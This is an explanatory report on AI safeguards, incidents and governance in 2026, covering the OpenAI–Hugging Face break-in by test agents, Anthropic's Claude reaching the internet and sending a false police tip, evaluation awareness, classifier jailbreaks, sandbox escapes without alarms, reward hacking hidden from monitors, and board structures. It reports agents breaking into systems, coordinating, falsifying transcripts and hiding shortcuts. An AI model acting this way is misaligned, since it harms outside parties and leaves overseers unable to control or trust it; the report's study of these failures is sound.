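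Still, the analysis suggests that competition could also undermine layered oversight at a company that never rushes a release. The two techniques with the fewest known weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, carry the highest safety tax, and Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to accept it for fear of falling behind. A company could then end up with several layers that carry a lower tax but fail together. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop the techniques with a high safety tax.

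Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared failures directly. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, and companies often check its actions before allowing them. Yang tested two kinds of check on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. The first was a list of 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious text. The second was an AI judge, a language model that reads the action and gives a verdict. Yang tested four different judges.

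Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. On a stricter count, which treats sending an action to a human reviewer as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, while the rules and a judge were equivalent to between about 1.9 and 2.1.

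A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other layers. An extra set of rules cut the rule list's misses by a fifth on the stricter count, but it caught none of the dangerous actions that three judges together had let through. A crude blocklist caught a few of those actions, even though it missed 86% of dangerous actions overall.

These results come from a fixed set of examples, and nobody was adapting attacks to get past the checks. On examples from outside the project, the rules missed about half of the dangerous actions. Some of the overlap between judges may arise because certain cases are hard for any checker. Yang could not determine how much, and estimates ranged from 32% to 62%.

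In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program separately and found that the versions failed together more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which also had substantial shared failures. It adds that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, a company that checks its newest model with that same model may get a less independent check as its models improve.

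A company gains more from adding a layer that works differently than from duplicating its best one. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that measure different things and use different technologies, signal paths and power sources. Budgets and reporting lines are the nearest equivalent to a power source in AI oversight. If the same executive sets the launch date and funds the safety team, the auditor and the monitoring software, the layers can all weaken together even if they differ in every technical respect.

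### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the open internet.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation it had carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly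 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

The technical report from OpenAI gives the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know of the message board |
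| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service | Another alert led responders to a serious compromise. They took the service offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, then broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | OpenAI did not notice |
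| 16–17 July | Had lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | No longer had ExploitGym running | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

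OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what was happening after staff first saw signs of it. In that time, its people and tools repeatedly noticed parts of the problem, but noticing them did not lead OpenAI to stop it. The responders on 27 June recognised that agents were using a message board, but the leaders in charge on 5 July still did not know about it. They treated the compromise as a security fault to repair, so the repairs wiped the board without addressing the behaviour that had created it.

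The alert that finally led to the discovery concerned OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. The connection might have been discovered anyway, because investigators at Hugging Face had found an OpenAI server's address in their evidence. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about the break-in.

Several safeguards were not operating. OpenAI had turned off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not cover these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well the monitoring works, since OpenAI had improved its techniques with hindsight.

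These gaps all arose because OpenAI treated the work as an internal test inside a secure environment, and so applied fewer of its other protections. When the environment failed, little was left to stop the agents. An internal test of hacking skill arguably needed more layers of protection than a finished product, because the company had deliberately removed the product's restraints for the test.

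The higher layers became involved late. In OpenAI's account, the board's safety committee appears only as part of the governance process that reviewed the investigation and the repairs. On 29 July METR agreed to investigate, and its team then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions with METR. The questions did not include whether the safeguards had worked.

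METR's investigation also had a shared weakness, because it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to review transcripts that were too long for people to read in full. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR judged these falsifications to be obvious, small-scale trials, but larger ones could mislead both monitors and investigators, because they depend on the same records.

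OpenAI says it has since made several changes. It shut down the research model, paused some training and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are given tools in training or tests. High-risk work has two separate layers of network isolation, and a new procedure is meant to make clear who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

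The most important change may be making a pause the default. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, responders to the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes a tired or hurried responder more likely to pause it when in doubt. METR did not assess these plans, so the evidence that they work still comes only from OpenAI.

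### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar problems. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment. As at OpenAI, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the open connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

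The models' behaviour was also at fault. Anthropic stresses that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic paused some training and moved staff to security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

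In October, Anthropic reported cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in the headline of Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

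OpenAI notified Hugging Face within about a day of the alert on 19 July, but it was slow to give notice in another case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

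The Hugging Face incident differs from most of these cases in its scale and in the cooperation between agents, but the weaknesses behind it are more widespread. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst. Amodei argues that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Anthropic found its own cases only after a rival's disclosure, so openness between companies can help them detect incidents.

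### Pressure, immature methods or ordinary error?

Some of these failures were ordinary errors of a kind that also happens in organisations with no rivals. Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other about an internet connection, and people at OpenAI failed to pass on what they had seen in May.

Immature methods explain much of the models' behaviour. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of these may be impossible, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also, usually without realising it, rewarded agents during training for reaching answers by unintended routes. It found that this kind of behaviour increased over a training run that contributed to the research model. Nobody yet has a reliable way to train an agent to persist with a hard task but give up on an impossible one.

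The evidence for commercial pressure is weaker. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. That could be a sign of haste, but responders who believed they had fixed the fault would probably have done the same. OpenAI also monitored its staff's use of coding agents more thoroughly than its research tests. Cost may have been a reason, since OpenAI now says it is using significantly more computing power for monitoring, but OpenAI does not explain the difference in its account.

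The research model's persistence has a more indirect commercial link. OpenAI trained the model to keep working for long periods because complex tasks depend on it, and customers presumably value this persistence for the same reason. It also kept agents searching for a way to pass tasks they could not solve.

The most direct allegation is the New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside safety warnings. Even if the report is accurate, the executives may have misjudged the danger rather than put speed first. The commentator Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, connects the two problems, describing monitoring as inadequate for the models' abilities and saying that leading companies feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma. That is a plausible explanation of why companies might neglect monitoring, but it is not evidence of who made a particular decision at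 OpenAI, or why.

To test the explanation, an investigator would have to compare how often staff dismissed warnings when a release was urgent and at other times. OpenAI's timeline gives the times of alerts, break-ins and repairs to the minute, but it doesn't include release deadlines.

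## What do technical safeguards cost, and do they keep up?

Outsiders can measure some of the burden of safeguards, even though they can rarely tell whether a deadline influenced a particular decision. Safeguards take up a developer's staff time and computing power, delay its releases, and wrongly refuse some harmless requests.

Filters on user prompts and model responses have become far cheaper since early 2025. But testing a model before release still delays sales, and monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

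### Testing before release

An evaluation usually starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a particular harm. Staff write tasks that represent the difficult steps, then try to get the model's best performance on them, for example by giving it better tools or turning off its refusals. This stage, called elicitation, matters because a determined criminal may spend months learning to use the model well. Staff then compare the results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

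Staff can run safety tests on early versions of a model, but they can test what customers will get only once the model is finished, and by then the company is ready to sell it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers days for work that had once taken months. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published the report weeks after releasing the model. Google may have finished the tests on time, but outsiders could not examine the results until people were already using the model.

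The clearest figures for 2026 measure how much material companies test or review, not how many days they take, so they don't show whether that squeeze has eased. But testing has certainly become more work, because evaluators must now contain the models they test. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. Several teams worked on the changes, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI resumed most testing around 1 October. AISI has no product to launch, but a company that paused its tests for as long would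 have to delay a release or go ahead without the results.

Models also increasingly suspect they are being tested, a problem that extra time would not solve. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that this could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. By December, AISI had tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for alignment. The model considered whether it might be in such a test in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

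Anthropic takes a narrower measurement, using tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model took a situation for a test and that this affected a choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

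How often a model suspects it is being tested can greatly change the results of a safety evaluation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 43% of the time, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of about 2.9%. If it suspects one 96% of the time, they will measure 0.2% and may conclude that the model is 25 times safer than it is.

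A model can also mistake a real target for a simulated one, and may then do harm that it would otherwise avoid. When Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests, its instructions had described the environment as a simulation without internet access. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its safety case that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but AISI's experience with internet access suggests that realism also creates risks.

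### Screening requests and answers

Classifiers are the layer with the best public figures on cost. These programs sort material into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for content that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards that work for most of the dangerous questions in a field.

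In the first version, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the two classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic acknowledged in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the extra refusals frustrated users with harmless questions.

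Classifiers that read requests and answers separately also missed some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered a dangerous question through computer code, or told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings" in its reply. The request and the answer could then each look harmless when read alone. Anthropic's researchers first tried a single classifier that read both together. It was harder to fool, but it used 50% more computing power than the system it replaced.

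Screening in two stages reduced the computation required. While the model writes its answer, a simple formula called a linear probe checks the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. The probe reuses calculations the model has already done, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a small version of Claude that reads the whole exchange. The system then combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags only trigger the second check.

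Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first is the two-classifier design as it stood just before this work:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses that attackers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
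| Two stages without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The newest system in the table adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the first one added about as much computing as the original 2025 version. Refusals fell from about 3,800 per million to 500 per million, although most of the drop came before the two-stage design. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure counts extra refusals in a sample of conversations, while the newer one counts queries over a month. Some of the 500 may also have been dangerous requests the system was right to refuse.

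The evidence that the newest system protects better is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found between one and two, so the difference could easily be luck. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. But experts working outside Anthropic's paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic.

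AISI's tests offer some outside support for the general trend. Its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier generation of models and several hours for a later one, according to the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

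The probe results also support combining layers that work differently. The probe's scores were less correlated with the second classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other, and pairing the probe with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than pairing two classifiers. That combination was also cheaper, so commercial pressure and safety favoured the same design in this case.

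### Monitoring models at work

Classifiers of this kind check a conversation, but an agent may run for hours and do harm through a series of actions that each look ordinary. Developers therefore often have a second AI model monitor the agent's actions and written reasoning, and block an action or alert a person if something looks wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists both ordinary mistakes and unauthorised actions among the things such a monitor should catch.

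Monitoring can happen before an action takes effect or afterwards. A monitor that must approve each action can prevent harm, but it slows the agent down, and every false alarm interrupts useful work. Reviewing the logs later avoids both problems but leaves the company to deal with harm already done. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude in both ways.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases similar to Claude's break-ins. Anthropic used a simple scan to find transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then examined the resulting 9.2 million more closely. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, about 80 people would have needed a full year to review those 9.2 million.

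Anthropic wanted to disclose incidents quickly, which affected the quality of an earlier search. It had AI agents look for the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff found the missing set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

In December 2026, AISI published a technical report suggesting that models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had forecast the decline in May in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews.

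A monitor can read a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's results from 凤凰网科技, explains how AISI measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

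AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Its escapes without an alarm made up about 16% of all runs. A newer model from a company that AISI did not name succeeded in 32% of its attempts.

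These tests measured whether the models could escape when told to, and Mythos 5.2 ran without its usual safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so, a company that keeps the same monitor while its models improve may get less protection each year for the same money.

### When training hides the evidence

A company can also make its monitoring worse by accident. When models cheat in training, known as reward hacking, their reasoning often mentions the shortcut. A developer may be tempted to penalise these mentions, which can remove the evidence that monitoring relies on.

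In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google mistakenly let a penalty for shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training.

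The change is larger than those percentages may make it seem. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46 while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen an improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

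This restraint requires a company's researchers to leave embarrassing passages in the record and find the cause of each shortcut, which is slower than training the model to stop mentioning it.

### Can people still check the work?

AI now produces much of the work that safety staff would need to check. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If reading one engineer's daily code took an hour in 2024, it would now take over 45 hours. Volume is a crude measure, since some code is routine and automated tests can check part of it, but no company could hire enough people to close a gap of that size.

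AI is taking on research more slowly. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. The estimate depends partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google reports a smaller effect at its own laboratories. It found that AI had automated some parts of AI research without significantly accelerating the whole process, and that people remained involved.

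Anthropic plans to handle the growing volume with more AI. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a goal called "eyes on everything". The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to check them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the published principles for its models.

Without such a system, people would have to rely on sampling, which works well for common faults but very badly for rare ones. Staff would have had to read more than 75 million of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, chosen at random, to have an even chance of finding at least one of the four break-ins. AI can direct people to the few thousand transcripts that matter, but people then see only what the AI selects.

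In the same policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments while also being able to manipulate the evidence, and it calls for very high standards of proof at that point. Its August risk report already includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. METR's staff reviewed the same part of the report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the report. They could therefore check Anthropic's reasoning but not the underlying logs.

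The most useful human work may therefore be checking the monitor. Staff can plant known examples of bad behaviour in the logs and count how many the monitor flags. This test takes far fewer people than reading all the logs, and it gives a company a figure to track from one model to the next. It cannot reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to plant.

### Which safeguards customers will pay for

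Some safeguards make a product better. A classifier that blocks fewer harmless questions annoys fewer users, and a business that gives an agent access to its files will want a monitor that stops the agent from deleting them. An accurate filter that is cheap to run can also let a company sell a capable model widely instead of restricting it to a few trusted customers.

Customers don't benefit directly when a company monitors its own research, spends another three weeks on tests or reads old logs for unreported incidents. These are the easiest safeguards to cut, and a company that cuts them may look more efficient until something goes wrong. Better engineering reduced the computing cost of Anthropic's classifiers by more than 95%, but a month of testing still delays a launch by a month unless the company can automate the tests or run more of them at once.

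Readable reasoning may be the hardest safeguard to protect from commercial pressure. Each word a model writes takes computing power and keeps the customer waiting, so a model that can solve the same problem without writing out its reasoning is likely to be faster and cheaper, but it also leaves its monitor less to read. AISI still considers monitoring useful but has seen no sign that the decline will reverse on its own, so developers may have to accept slower or more expensive models to keep the reasoning visible.

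## Can ownership and boards hold a company to its mission?

When customers will not pay for a safeguard, a company's directors must decide whether the company should. Directors have good reason to please whoever can remove them, and in most companies that is shareholders who want a return. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to change this by letting a body with a public mission choose all or most of their directors. At OpenAI that body is a charity, and at Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, so their directors may legally give up profit for the mission.

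### What the law asks of directors

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, which requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

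This duty is easy to satisfy. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026), the law protects directors who inform themselves, have no personal interest in the decision, and avoid anything that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a safety team asks for three more months of testing while a rival prepares to launch. If the directors read the team's report and considered the lost revenue, a court would probably uphold their decision whether they granted the time or refused it.

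Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation investors expected for Anthropic, 2% would be worth $30 billion. Since the listing, the $2 million threshold would require about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. Someone harmed by an AI model may be able to sue for the injury, but not for the directors' neglect of the public benefit.

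Such lawsuits are rare, partly because people who own enough shares to sue usually care most about the value of those shares. The main recent case, *Drakes Landing*, was a financial dispute. Two lenders to MPower Financing, which makes loans to international students, gained the right to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, which could have given them 85% of the company. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the board had not searched properly for a better deal. The court dismissed their case in July 2026 because they had to show that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, and their complaint covered only their own.

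The court also held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get the highest price when they sell it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. The law therefore protects directors who want to put the mission first but does little to compel other directors to do so.

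### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its founders, who included Musk and Sam Altman, wanted to develop AI for humanity's benefit without having to earn a financial return. But large models soon cost more than donations could cover. In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission.

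On 17 November 2023, that board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Neither OpenAI's investors nor its staff had any legal right to reverse the decision. However, Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days, the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

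The evidence is mixed on whether the episode was a defeat for safety, as it is often described. OpenAI's summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale attributes Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the reason, the nonprofit had enough votes to dismiss him but could not run an AI company without the company's staff and Microsoft's computing power.

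### What the 2025 restructuring left in place

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which its nonprofit would give up control. It withdrew that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit could not simply give away assets it held for a charitable purpose. This gave the two states more influence than they would have had over an ordinary public benefit corporation.

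On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that made it a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.

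The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require extra protections or stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Under the conditions agreed with Delaware, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. This is much stricter than the usual duty to balance interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general of significant governance changes.

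These powers have two weaknesses. First, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company at the time of the restructuring, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the committee's chair. Second, the committee's best-defined power is over releases, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped any release that management wanted.

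The conditions may not last either. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, one critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. The states could refuse, but a large employer and its investors would be pressuring them to agree.

In 2024, Musk sued OpenAI to enforce its original mission. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million, and he accused OpenAI of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had donated. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk also owned a competing AI company by then,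 which made him poorly placed to defend a charity's mission.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic designed its trust to give directors a reason to consider the public as well as shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security and are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in the company. Lawyers who helped create the trust were cautious about what it could achieve, and wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that the company regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment".

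The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees at the time of the filing, with a fifth seat empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That criticism is fair about the trustees' backgrounds, though the trustees can appoint directors or request reviewers who know more about AI.

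The trust has no vote on most shareholder matters. Its power comes from a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The listing left it with four seats but changed the rules for the others, and attached a condition to one of the trust's own:

| Seats on the board | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Holders of common shares | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders |
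| One | Holders of voting preferred shares | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders |
| Three | The trust | The trust |
| One | The trust | The trust, but a board committee can send its choice to a vote of employees |

The founders control the election of three directors and the trust freely elects three, so the remaining director would hold the deciding vote in a dispute between them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for this seat and let employees decide. It can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

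The nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice, is also less independent than it would be at most listed companies. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

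The trust had already lost its board majority because of an empty seat. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by late October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter in force just before the listing let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. He could therefore have prevailed if the board had split evenly at any time in those five months or more. There is no sign that it did, but the trust could have removed the possibility by filling the seat.

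### How shareholders could change the trust

Anthropic gave its shareholders a way to change the trust in case the trustees used their power badly. The lawyers who helped create the trust describe this power, which requires a supermajority of shareholders, as a safeguard for investors. They explain that the required share rises over time, as the technology becomes more powerful. The critical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* points out that shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If the threshold were low, the trustees would have little real power, because opposing investors would put their positions at risk.

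The threshold for shareholders to override the trust appears to have been high. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier charter that required either 85% of the voting power or separate majorities of several kinds of shareholder. Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors, hold non-voting shares. By October 2026, loops could find no override provision in the charter and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

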